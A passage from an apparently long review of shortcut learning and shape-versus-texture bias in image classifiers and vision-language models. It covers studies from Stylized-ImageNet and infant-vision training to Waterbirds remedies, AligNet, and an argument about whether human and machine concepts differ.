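| Photographs | Guessing | Grass rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 130 | 1,010 |
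| 2,000 | 2,000 | 700 | 1,200 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,100 | 2,000 |

With 2,000 photographs, the shape rule is well worth learning if there is no grass to go by, but the grass rule is better if there is. The shape rule becomes the better choice only at 4,500 photographs. This could explain why Shah and colleagues' networks ignored cues that they had enough examples to learn. It also suggests why collecting more pictures of the same kind often helps little. If two rules are equally accurate, the simpler one keeps its advantage no matter how much data is added.

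More data can even lead a network to rely on a cue that fails in a new setting. Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below or above five. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable cue. Each picture also carried one of many small watermarks, which were highly predictive but had to be memorised one by one. The account predicts that with more examples a network will move from colour to the digit's shape, and later to the watermarks, which fail in a new setting. The trained networks changed cues as predicted. However, the calculation describes an ideal compressor and does not explain how small adjustments to the weights would lead a network to the rule that compresses the data best.

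### Predictivity and availability

Training can also favour a cue because it is large or strong. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how reliably a cue indicates the label (its predictivity) from how easily a network can extract it (its availability). A network shows a shortcut bias if it relies on the more available cue more than the best possible classifier would.

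To vary the two properties separately, they generated examples from two hidden numbers, a core cue z_c and a shortcut cue z_s. Each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around +μ for one category and −μ for the other, so μ determines how often the number's sign gives the right category. For 90 per cent, μ is 1.28, and for 85 per cent it is 1.04. The network receives 100 numbers,

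x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c,

where w_s and w_c are fixed random directions. Raising α_s amplifies the shortcut without making it any more accurate, and an ideal classifier would simply correct for it.

When a core cue was right 90 per cent of the time and a shortcut was right 85 per cent of the time but 64 times as strong, real networks relied too much on the shortcut, and deeper networks did so more. Networks without a nonlinear step between their layers were relatively unbiased.

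The researchers also analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer. In their approximation, such a network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product α × μ. In the example, the shortcut overtakes the core cue once its amplification exceeds the core cue's by a factor of 1.28/1.04, or about 1.24. The result shows which cue the network favours but not by how much, and the difference could be slight near that threshold.

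A cue can be more available because it covers more pixels. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues trained a small ResNet on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours served as the two cues. When the circle was four times the square's area, the network was biased towards the circle even if its colour was the less reliable cue. On pictures from the Waterbirds test, networks also relied on the background more than its reliability warranted. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved their accuracy on birds shown against a mismatched background.

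The original conflict images favour texture because style transfer spreads it over the whole frame. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) started with white backgrounds and gradually restored the texture, and ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly. But the area texture covers in the test image can't fully explain the preference. When Tartaglini and colleagues removed the background texture completely, an ordinary ResNet-50 had only a slight shape bias, while a ResNet-50 trained without labels chose shape nearly every time. The two networks have the same design and were tested on the same images, so the difference between them must come from training.

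### A network that learns the shortcut first

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow the process step by step in a case simple enough for a proof. Each example is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1, and the label is

y = −x₁x₂.

The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule known as exclusive or. Neither number predicts the label on its own. The third number, x₃, is the shortcut, and it equals the label in all but a share λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are random.

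The network has two layers of weights and computes

f(x) = (1/p) Σ_j a_j max(0, w_j · x),

where each of the p hidden units has a list of input weights w_j and one output weight a_j. It starts with small random weights and adjusts both layers on batches of new examples. Learning then goes through three phases:

1. In a very short opening phase, each unit's weight on x₃ takes the same sign as its output weight. Units that started with opposite signs change over.
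2. The weight on x₃ then grows exponentially. The weights for exclusive or can grow by a similar percentage at each step, but they start far behind, because x₃ is useful alone and x₁ and x₂ are useful only in combination. The gap grows with the square root of d, so it is roughly a hundredfold for 10,000 inputs. By the end of this phase, the network's answer is simply x₃.
3. In the final phase, which takes up most of the training, the weight on x₃ grows more slowly and the weights for exclusive or hardly grow at all.

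The stall in the final phase comes from the penalty for wrong answers, which is usually −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. With this penalty, each example changes the weights in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.5 when the network is undecided between two labels and 0.01 when it is 99 per cent sure of the correct one. Once the shortcut makes the network confident about nearly every example, those examples do little to teach it other cues.

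LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the shortcut dominates if exceptions to it are rare enough, with λ far below 1/log d. The network then gets nearly all the examples that fit the shortcut right and nearly all the exceptions wrong. This happens even if it is trained on about as many examples as it would need to learn the exclusive-or function without a shortcut present, much like the 2,000 photographs in the invented case.

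If exceptions remain a fixed share of the data, the outcome can change. The network makes confident mistakes on them, and these mistakes eventually push the weight on x₃ back down. In simulations with 100 inputs and enough exceptions, several units picked up the exclusive-or rule after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for this case, but in a simplified version with a single unit, the weight for exclusive or grows at the rate

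R = 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ).

This is 0.40 if one example in ten is an exception and 0.014 if one in a thousand is, so learning the intended rule takes nearly 30 times as long in the second case.

The theorem concerns a tiny network and a shortcut that can be read from a single number, so it can't show what happens with photographs. But some of its details have parallels in larger networks. If an image model also has separate units for the shortcut and the intended rule, that would explain why retraining only its last layer can bring out shape information that its usual answers don't reflect.

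In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) looked for where shortcuts arise in three CNNs and a vision transformer. They trained some blocks of layers on pictures with a shortcut, such as a watermark, and the other blocks on the same pictures without it, then compared the errors. No single block was responsible. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the spurious cue, and later layers mostly by losing the useful one.

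### Architecture or data

These results suggest that both the data and the design of the network affect which cue it relies on, yet researchers have often attributed texture bias to only one of them. The evidence for attributing it to the data comes mainly from *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019), which used figures that the psychologist David Navon introduced in the 1970s. In these figures, many copies of a small letter form a large one, such as an H made of small S's. The large letter stands for shape and the small one for texture. Because both come from the same alphabet, neither is inherently harder to identify, whereas in an image of a cat with elephant skin, the shape or the texture might be.

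The researchers trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name either the large letter or the small one, then tested them on letter combinations that were not in the training data. Both networks learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and training time for the large ones. BagNet-17, which processes only patches 17 pixels wide, learned the small letters better. Naming the large letter therefore seems to require information from a larger area, which ordinary CNNs can evidently use.

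Replacing convolution with a form of attention, which weights information from neighbouring positions, also made little difference. On the original conflict images, the shape bias was 20 per cent with attention and 23 per cent without. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith conclude that the training data matter most, and they could shift the bias much further by altering the training photographs.

Kayyam argues the opposite from an experiment with even simpler pictures. Networks learned to tell squares from circles in images 28 pixels wide. Every square was striped and every circle dotted, so either shape or texture was enough to tell them apart. The objects varied in size and position, so the networks couldn't rely on those cues. Every network did almost perfectly on new pictures of the same kind. When Kayyam swapped the textures, accuracy collapsed because the networks followed texture instead of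 shape. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone.

The two experiments are compatible, because they gave the networks different choices.

| Training pictures | Does shape predict the label? | Does texture predict the label? | What networks learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, named by the large letter | Yes | No | Shape |
| Letters, named by the small letter | No | Yes | Texture |
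| Striped squares and dotted circles | Yes | Yes | Texture |

The letter experiment tests whether a network can learn shape when no other cue works, and the other experiment tests which cue it learns when more than one works. Similarly, Shah and colleagues' networks learned the complex cues perfectly when no simple cue was available, but ignored them when one was present.

The letter experiment doesn't settle the question of preference, and it defines texture loosely. A small S is a local shape, so the result might not carry over to fur or stripes. Kayyam's experiment uses real surface patterns, but it doesn't show that convolution causes the reliance on texture. Texture alone was consistently easier than shape alone across the models, which included a multilayer perceptron, a network with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. Kayyam writes that any reliance on texture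 in such a network must come from the data.

The pictures may make texture more available than shape. A circle 12 pixels across covers about 113 of the 144 pixels in a square of the same width, so the shapes differ in only about 31 pixels, at the corners. Their textures differ over the whole interior. A fairer test would use shapes and textures that occupy similar numbers of pixels and that networks learn equally fast when trained on each cue alone. If CNNs still relied on texture and other designs did not, that would be good evidence that architecture causes the preference.

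Kayyam has some evidence that design matters. A CNN that allows fewer units to be active at once relied less on texture, even though the data was unchanged. The improvement disappeared on textured versions of two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. The published abstract *Position* also argues that studies reporting a shape bias have often measured sensitivity to fragments of contour. This criticism only partly applies to the letter experiment, because BagNet-17's difficulty suggests that small fragments were not enough.

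### What people fail to learn

People also pass over cues that would serve them better. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) taught people and CNNs to sort unfamiliar figures into five categories. Each figure consisted of 30 to 55 coloured patches in five straight segments, and the arrangement of the segments gave the figure its shape, which indicated the category. A second cue also indicated the category. Depending on the experiment, this was a patch of a certain colour in a certain place, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure.

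Twenty-five people took part in each experiment. In each of 300 training trials, they saw a figure for one second, chose a category and learned whether they were right. Between training trials, they also took tests without feedback, on figures that had both cues, only one cue, or two conflicting cues. The main network, a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, learned the new categories from 2,000 figures.

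When shape and another cue were both perfectly reliable, people relied on shape in three of the four experiments. When only the patch, the segment colour or the patch size was available, they were right 20 to 24 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The network favoured these other cues over shape.

Malhotra and colleagues then made shape less useful. The segments were scattered at random in a fifth of the training figures, while the other cue was always present. Someone who used only shape and guessed the rest could be right at most 84 per cent of the time. The network switched almost entirely to the more reliable cue, but people still used shape and scored 18 to 24 per cent without it. The exception was the colour of the whole figure, where people generally used either colour or shape. Thirteen of 25 people relied on colour when the two cues were equally reliable, and 18 of another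 25 did when colour was more reliable.

Competition from shape doesn't fully explain the failures. In another experiment, the figures had no consistent shape, and each group of ten people had only one useful cue to find.

| Only useful cue | People's accuracy on new figures |
|---|---|
| Colour of the whole figure | 98.7% |
| Average size of the patches | 52.4% |
| Colour of one segment | 21.5% |
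| Colour and place of one patch | 17.5% |

The network learned all four. People did no better when Malhotra and colleagues told them which kind of cue to look for, showed each figure for three seconds and offered more money. In a pilot study, people could point to where a patch had been after it disappeared, so they could see the patches well enough. The researchers suspect that memory is the obstacle, because learning from segment colours requires a person to remember five colours from each figure and compare them with those of earlier figures in the same category.

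Whole-figure colour and shape are highly available to people, in the sense used for networks, but the colour of one segment is not. Like Shah and colleagues' networks, people keep using a cue that is right less often than another visible cue. But different cues are easy for people and for networks. A network processes every patch at once and has no comparable memory limit, so a single coloured patch can be an easy cue for it.

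People's preference for shape was also harder to change. Malhotra and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50 that had learned a shape bias from pictures with misleading textures. It used shape more than the ordinary network did, but it still relied mainly on the other cue when that cue was more reliable. It did so even when the researchers froze every layer except the last, so that the network could only reweight the features it already detected.

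A lifetime among objects that differ in shape may have given the participants a much firmer habit than one round of training gave the network. The participants also had less practice in the experiment, since they saw 300 figures while the network went through its 2,000 repeatedly until it stopped improving. Malhotra and colleagues accept that some people might have switched to the better cue with much more training, at least when that cue was the size of the patches.

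## Whether different training or larger models remove the differences

Researchers have tried to make image models more like people by changing the training pictures, building larger models, adding language, and training on human judgements. A method can raise the score it was designed to raise, such as shape bias, and change little else. Tests it was not designed for, such as recognising noisy photographs, give better evidence of whether the model has become more like people. A model that does well on those tests may still disagree with people about which pictures are hard or which objects are alike.

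### Training on repainted photographs

To find out whether ResNet-50 relies on texture because of its design or because of ImageNet, Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet, a version of the collection with each photograph repainted in the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434. The labels stay the same and the outlines mostly survive, but one lemur may have thick brushstrokes and the next pale washes, so texture no longer helps to identify a lemur. The conflict images had been made with a different style-transfer program, so the network could not do well on them just by learning the marks left by the program that made Stylized-ImageNet.

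Tests of BagNet-9, which can only use patches nine pixels wide, confirmed that repainting the photographs had removed most of the value of local cues. Its top-5 accuracy on new pictures was 70 per cent when it was trained and tested on ordinary photographs, and 10 per cent when it was trained and tested on repainted ones. ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 93 to 79 per cent.

Training on the repainted pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22 to 81 per cent, so the same design can learn to prefer either shape or texture. The table shows how this affected its accuracy on ordinary photographs. It also gives a score out of 100 for object detection, in which a network must draw a box around each object and name it.

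| Training pictures | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Repainted pictures | 60.2% | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Both, then photographs again | 76.7% | 75.1 |

Object detection improved only when training combined repainted and ordinary pictures. The network trained on repainted pictures alone had a shape bias of 81 per cent but detected objects no better than the ordinary network. Geirhos and colleagues attribute the improvement to shape, since the box drawn around an object has to fit its outline, but greater variety in the training pictures could explain it without any change in the preferred cue.

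The benefits extended to distorted pictures. The network trained only on repainted pictures coped better than the ordinary one with every distortion tested except blur, although it had never trained on any of them. Blur was perhaps an exception because paintings are full of sharp edges. Training on both repainted and ordinary pictures also reduced errors on 13 of 15 common kinds of damage, including noise, snow and compression.

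Agreement with people improved less, as both the comparison of mistakes and Doshi and colleagues' animal anagrams showed.

### Colour changes, blur and larger crops

Repainted photographs look unlike anything people learn from. Hermann and colleagues tried alterations closer to everyday experience and also changed how training pictures are cropped. Standard training uses a random part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8 per cent of its area. A crop that small often cuts off a cat's outline but still contains fur. When they cropped the centre of each photograph instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent, though its accuracy fell from 76.6 to 70.7 per cent.

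They then added changes one at a time, so each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it. The last column gives accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet categories.

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour changes | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
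| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Alterations applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The network named the shape in 11.7 per cent of the conflict images at the start and 38.3 per cent at the end, so the rise in the ratio is not just an effect of losing texture. The first three alterations lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point, and the later ones lowered it by nearly five more.

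Recognition of sketches also improved, but most of the gain came with the colour changes. After blur was added, the shape bias rose from 30.7 to 62.2 per cent, while accuracy on sketches rose by only 1.5 points. A higher shape bias evidently does not always make a network much better at recognising drawings.

### Imitating an infant's vision

A newborn sees a blurred world with faint contrast and little colour. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) asked whether this poor early vision teaches people to rely on shape. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and used them to degrade a network's training pictures, severely at first and then gradually less.

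Blur and colour are simple to imitate. For contrast, they used the fact that any picture is a sum of waves, from broad ones that carry the layout to fine ones that carry wrinkles and fur. At a simulated age of t months, they deleted every wave weaker than

T = β P (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1),

where P is the strength of the strongest wave in the picture and C is contrast sensitivity at that age, from 0 to an adult's 1. The constants β and λ set how strict the limit is at birth and how quickly it relaxes. As C approaches 1, T approaches 0 and all the detail returns.

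Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories. The ordinary network had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0 per cent. A mild version of the infant training raised the shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0 per cent. A stronger version reached 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. The version they chose for its shape bias reached 0.90, within the range they give for people. These figures are medians over the sixteen shape categories, so they are not strictly comparable with the overall percentages in other studies.

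Two controls help identify the cause. In one, the network received the same degraded pictures in random order instead of from worst to best. Its shape bias was clearly lower after the first 20 simulated months, so the order matters as well as the variety. In the other, the researchers imitated only some aspects of development. Contrast alone produced a shape bias of 0.73, blur alone 0.41, and all three aspects together 0.85. Earlier studies of this kind had concentrated on blur.

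The stronger version also did much better on pictures with noise, snow or compression, even though these defects were not part of the infant's view. Its accuracy on blurred objects and faces fell roughly as people's did. This shows only that blur reduced accuracy by a similar amount, not that the same pictures became hard for both.

Lu and colleagues also used IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 pictures of scenes, such as a forest or a city, whose parts form the shape of a cat, a teapot or another object. Shape recall is the share of pictures for which a model's answer belongs to the hidden shape's category.

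| Model | Shape recall |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 8.7% |
| ResNet-50, repainted pictures | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.2% |
| Infant training, mild version | 16.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.2% |
| Infant training, version with the highest shape bias | 36.2% |

The network trained on repainted pictures does poorly here despite its high shape bias, while the infant training carries over to an unfamiliar kind of shape. The comparison with the vision-language models is less reliable. Lu and colleagues write that they explicitly told these models to look for the shape, but the prompt they print only asks for one of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, so a model could name the scene without misunderstanding the question. The score therefore depends both on whether a model can find the hidden shape and on whether it names the shape rather than the scene. Even the best network named the shape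 in little more than a third of the pictures.

### Much larger models

ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion adjustable weights trained on four billion pictures, had the highest shape bias recorded for a classifier until 2023. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) compares it with smaller networks on the 17 kinds of altered picture in the 2021 benchmark. The last column of the table gives error consistency (κ), which measures how much more a model's mistakes overlap with people's than chance would predict. The figures for people come from Wolff and colleagues.

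| Observer | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered pictures | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| Large ViT, 21,000-category ImageNet | 42% | 73% | 0.21 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| People | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |

Between the network in the top row and ViT-22B, the gap with people in shape bias shrinks by at least three quarters, and accuracy on altered pictures rises from far below people's to above it. The overlap between the networks' mistakes and people's hardly changes. The networks differ in training data as well as size, so the comparison does not show which of the two raised the shape bias.

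Different kinds of agreement with people can move in opposite directions during a single training run. *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) tested copies of a CLIP model saved at successive stages of training. Over time, the model's texture bias fell and it became less sensitive to noise. But its estimates of how much a distortion changes a picture matched people's ratings of image quality best in the early stages, then got worse. This match had a correlation of 0.85 with texture bias, so the model agreed best with people's ratings when its reliance on texture was least like theirs. Because only one model was tested, this does not show that one change caused the other.

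### Asking for shape or for texture

Vision-language models that answer questions join an image encoder, often CLIP's, to a language model, so their answers can depend on how a user words the question. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed many such models the original conflict images and asked which of sixteen options best described each image. Most had a shape bias between 53 and 74 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for ResNet-50 and 96 per cent for people.

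The full models' shape bias differed from that of their encoders alone, ranging from 9.5 points lower to 7.4 points higher. The encoder's output evidently contained both cues, and the language model then selected one. One model that the researchers examined closely usually gave nearly all the probability to one cue. The shape's category and the texture's category were its two most probable answers for only 18 per cent of the images.

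Gavrikov and colleagues then explicitly asked the models for the shape or the texture, and had a language model search for wordings that pushed the answers further. In one model, the shape bias ranged from 49 to 72 per cent depending only on the wording, which had little effect on how often the model named either cue correctly. It was easier to push the model towards texture than towards shape. The search used the test images, so it shows that such wordings exist but not how well they would work on new pictures.

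CLIP by itself is also sensitive to wording. Jaini and colleagues obtained a shape bias of 80 per cent when they described each category with one phrase, and 57 per cent when they averaged over 80 phrases. However, the single phrase gave lower accuracy on altered pictures, 55 per cent compared with 71 per cent for the average.

People respond to instructions too. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to report the texture, their shape bias fell from 96 to about 70 per cent. For models that take instructions, shape bias depends on both the model and the question, so two models are comparable only if they received the same question.

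### When the flat picture misleads

By 2026, Athreya and Malladi had found a few commercial models whose mistakes on silhouettes overlapped with people's mistakes as much as different people's mistakes overlapped with each other. But a model can recognise a silhouette without working out how a scene is laid out in depth. In *CueClash*, Dan (2026) tested that ability by having models judge whether statements about computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones on a grey floor were true.

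One statement is that a pink cube would fit through the gap between two other objects. This is true, because the cube measures 1.12 units on the floor and the gap 1.85. But the cube looks too big in the picture, where it is 132 pixels wide and the gap only 60, because it is nearer the camera. Other statements concern which of two objects is taller or closer, whether they touch, and whether one stands between two others. For each kind of statement, Dan names a cue that someone could get from the flat picture alone, and balances the statements so that a model using only that cue would score 50 per cent.

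The table gives accuracy on 600 statements of medium difficulty, with the models set to reason only briefly. Dan states both of GPT-5.5's figures, and the others follow from each model's overall accuracy and the gap between its two scores.

| Model | Flat cue right | Flat cue wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 94% | 69% |

Some of the accuracy gap has other causes. In the statements about touching where the flat cue misleads, another object always hides the point of contact, and many of the misleading "between" statements are borderline cases. Without these two kinds of statement, the gap shrinks from 21 to 12 points for Opus 5.5, from 35 to 27 for GPT-5.5 and from 25 to 21 for Gemini. The gap is largest for statements about fitting through an opening. When the flat cue misled on these, GPT-5.5 was right only 33 per cent of the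 time, worse than guessing, but reached 57 per cent with more reasoning.

The models could reason about space. When Dan gave them the objects' positions on the floor and a definition of each relation, they answered 99 to 100 per cent of the statements correctly. They had trouble working out the positions from the picture. The problem also appeared in ordinary photographs, where all three models were less accurate when the object lower in the frame was farther away.

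Human vision is not a perfect standard here, because people also perceive depth as somewhat compressed. Dan asked the models to draw each scene from above and measured how much of the compression they undid with

ln(m/c) / ln(1/c),

where c is the ratio of depth to width in a map copied straight from the picture, and m is the same ratio in the model's map, both relative to the true layout. The result is 0 for a copy and 1 for the true layout. Opus 5.5 scored about 0.6, close to what earlier studies found for people looking at real scenes. GPT-5.5 scored about 0 on the medium scenes and 0.12 on the hard ones. Since the human figures come from other scenes, they do not show how large a gap people would have on the statements themselves.

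### Classifying by generating pictures

Programs that generate images seem to know what a cow on a beach looks like, because they can draw one. Jaini and colleagues turned three of them into classifiers. With Imagen, a diffusion model, they add noise to a test picture and have the program remove it several times, guided each time by a different description, such as "A bad photo of a dog". The answer is the category y with the smallest average error,

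E[w ‖x − x̂(y)‖²],

where x is the test picture, x̂(y) is its reconstruction with description y, and w is a weight that depends on the amount of noise. If the picture shows a dog with the texture of clocks, the description "dog" should allow a closer reconstruction than "clock", provided the program cares more about layout than about surface.

Imagen had a shape bias of 99 per cent, slightly above the human average. Its mistakes also overlapped with people's more than any earlier model's had. This may mean that human vision also relies on some ability to generate what it sees.

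Wolff and colleagues suspected a simpler cause. Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail much as blurring does. To check this, they shrank or blurred the test pictures given to an ordinary CLIP model, without retraining it.

| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered pictures | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
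| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP | 60% | 78% | 0.28 |
| CLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 | 91% | 75% | 0.35 |
| CLIP, pictures blurred | 96% | 72% | 0.37 |

Blurring gave CLIP the same shape bias as people and a larger overlap with their mistakes than Imagen had. A model therefore does not need to be able to generate pictures to achieve either result. It is less clear whether shrinking explains the shape bias of all three generators, because Parti and Stable Diffusion received pictures of 256 by 256 and 512 by 512 pixels and still had shape biases above 90 per cent. Despite this strong preference for shape, their mistakes were no more human-like, as measured by κ, than those of the unaltered CLIP model.

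Part of CLIP's rise in κ may come from its lower accuracy. Two observers who are right on 78 and 72 per cent of the pictures can reach a κ of at most about 0.84, while observers with equal accuracy can reach 1. If CLIP's κ had grown only in proportion to this limit, it would have risen from 0.28 to 0.33. It rose to 0.37, which suggests that blurring also changed which pictures CLIP got wrong, though this comparison is rough because the benchmark averages many conditions.

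Wolff and colleagues think blurring works because it imitates the conditions of the human test. The participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second, too short for the human visual system to pass on much fine detail. The most effective blur was close to the filter that earlier measurements of human vision predict. People get more fine detail when they look for longer, so the same blur might then make a model less like them. Blurring also only removes a cue that competes with shape, without giving the model any new knowledge of shape.

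Jaini and colleagues' controls also show that shape bias can rise while other scores fall. Training a ResNet-50 with the kind of noise that diffusion models use raised its shape bias from 21 to 57 per cent. Adding the noise during testing as well raised it to 78 per cent, but accuracy on altered pictures fell to 43 per cent and κ to 0.18, below the ordinary network's 0.21.

The way a model is trained may still matter when nothing else varies. Generators and classifiers usually differ in design, size and data, so Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained a single design in eleven different mixtures of the two goals. They used the identity

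log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x),

where the first term on the right rewards naming picture x correctly as y, and the second rewards modelling what pictures look like. A number α between 0 and 1 sets the weight of the second term.

They compared the networks with people on six tests, including judgements of gloss, uncertainty about ambiguous pictures, conflict images and the parts of an object that people find most informative. On every test, an intermediate α gave the best match, often near 0.5. Training at α = 1 does not use the labels at all, so poor results on naming tests are to be expected. The comparison with α = 0, ordinary classifier training, is more informative, and adding some training in modelling pictures improved the match with people on all six tests. This is better evidence of broad agreement than a high shape bias, though the best α differed from test to test.

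### Birds on the wrong background

Larger CLIP models lost less accuracy than smaller ones on the unusual backgrounds of CounterAnimal, but they still lost some. Other remedies directly target the link between an object and its background. Researchers often test them on Waterbirds, whose training set contains 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95 per cent of these pictures but wrong on every bird in the two small groups. Researchers therefore usually report worst-group accuracy, which is a classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

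Roder and Schweighofer compare several remedies that work in different ways:

- Worst-group training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty in the group where it is currently highest, so that 56 waterbirds on land can count for as much as thousands of landbirds on land.
- Last-layer retraining keeps everything the network has learned to detect and relearns only how much each feature counts, using a set with equal numbers from every group.
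- Background swapping, their own method, cuts the birds out, fills the holes in the scenery and pastes each bird onto a randomly chosen background. A small network finds the birds after learning from 287 pictures with marked outlines.

The table shows worst-group accuracy when the training set includes the two small groups and when the researchers leave them out.

| Training | With the small groups | Without them |
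|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Worst-group training | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Background swapping | about 93% | 92.2% |

Retraining the last layer works very well if counterexamples exist, which suggests that the ordinary network had already learned to detect the birds but gave the background too much weight. Without counterexamples, both this method and worst-group training fail because they have no way to identify which features to discount. Background swapping avoids this problem by creating its own counterexamples.

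The method did so well on Waterbirds partly because that test consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds, and the method trains on pictures made the same way. It also did best on two other collections that Roder and Schweighofer tried, but all three involve backgrounds. Someone has to know in advance that the background is the problem. Swapping it doesn't train a network to rely on a bird's shape rather than its plumage, and would do nothing about a shortcut based on the bird itself.

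A more general remedy had a much smaller effect. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, used language models to guide image classifiers without telling them anything about backgrounds. One version adds to the usual penalty the term

(λ/N²) ‖S_v − S_l‖²,

where S_v lists how similar the network finds each pair of the N pictures in a batch, S_l lists how similar a language model finds the descriptions of their categories, and λ sets how much this counts. The other version passes the image features through a fixed piece of a language model on their way to the final answer.

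Although the method was not built for this test, its first version raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 12.5 to 18.2 per cent, and its second raised it to 20.2 per cent. But guessing between the two possible answers would give 50 per cent, so the classifiers still followed the background most of the time.

### Learning from human judgements of similarity

All these methods change pictures or models and then test whether the models behave more like people. Networks can also be trained directly on human judgements. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues first showed that people's odd-one-out choices can be used to reweight the information a network already contains. Their later method, AligNet, published in *Nature* in 2025, changes the networks themselves. Because people cannot judge millions of pictures, AligNet fits a teacher model to human choices about objects from THINGS, then trains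 other networks to reproduce the similarities it predicts.

An earlier version of the paper, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), tests the trained networks on new human choices at three levels of abstraction. Agreement with people improved most on coarse distinctions between kinds of object, which the THINGS choices mainly capture. It improved less on fine distinctions, and the networks still agreed with people far less than people agreed with each other. The smaller gain is more interesting because neither the teacher nor the other networks had learned from human judgements of that kind.

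In one setting, the networks matched the most common human answer more often than the human reliability score of 89.2 per cent. A program that always gave the most common answer would score 100 per cent, so exceeding the human score does not make the networks more humanlike than people. The networks had become good at predicting the typical answer but did not reproduce how individuals differ.

AligNet comes closer than the other methods to training for general agreement with people, but it rewards a network only for matching people's judgements, not for using the same cues. A network can learn to group a lemon with a banana, as people do when they think of both as fruit, and still identify each by its skin.

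## What follows about human and machine concepts

Most of the experiments on cues support the same kind of argument, which runs from altered pictures to a conclusion about concepts:

1. A person and a network give the same labels to ordinary photographs.
2. Changing one cue in the photographs changes the answers of one of them but not the other's.
3. So they sort pictures by different properties.
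4. So their concepts differ in content, although both use the same name.

Steps 1 and 2 report observations, and steps 3 and 4 draw inferences from them.

### How far each step holds

Step 1 is only ever roughly true, since two observers rarely make exactly the same mistakes. It still matters because it rules out the simpler explanation that the network can't recognise the object. A network that couldn't recognise cows in a field would also miss them on a beach, and missing them there wouldn't show that it relied on grass.

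Step 2 requires changing a single cue and testing both people and models on the result. Many studies don't do both. Style transfer alters colour and background as well as texture, and Xiao and colleagues never showed people the swapped backgrounds. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes a cleaner case. Hummel and Stankiewicz taught people to recognise figures made of a few joined lines, then showed them two kinds of altered figure. One kind had a single line moved from above its neighbour to below it, or the reverse. The other had two lines moved, which changed more of the picture but kept all the above-below relations. People often mistook figures with the same relations for the originals, but rarely did so when a relation had changed. Networks trained on the original figures accepted both kinds as originals, even after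 extra training on relations of this sort.

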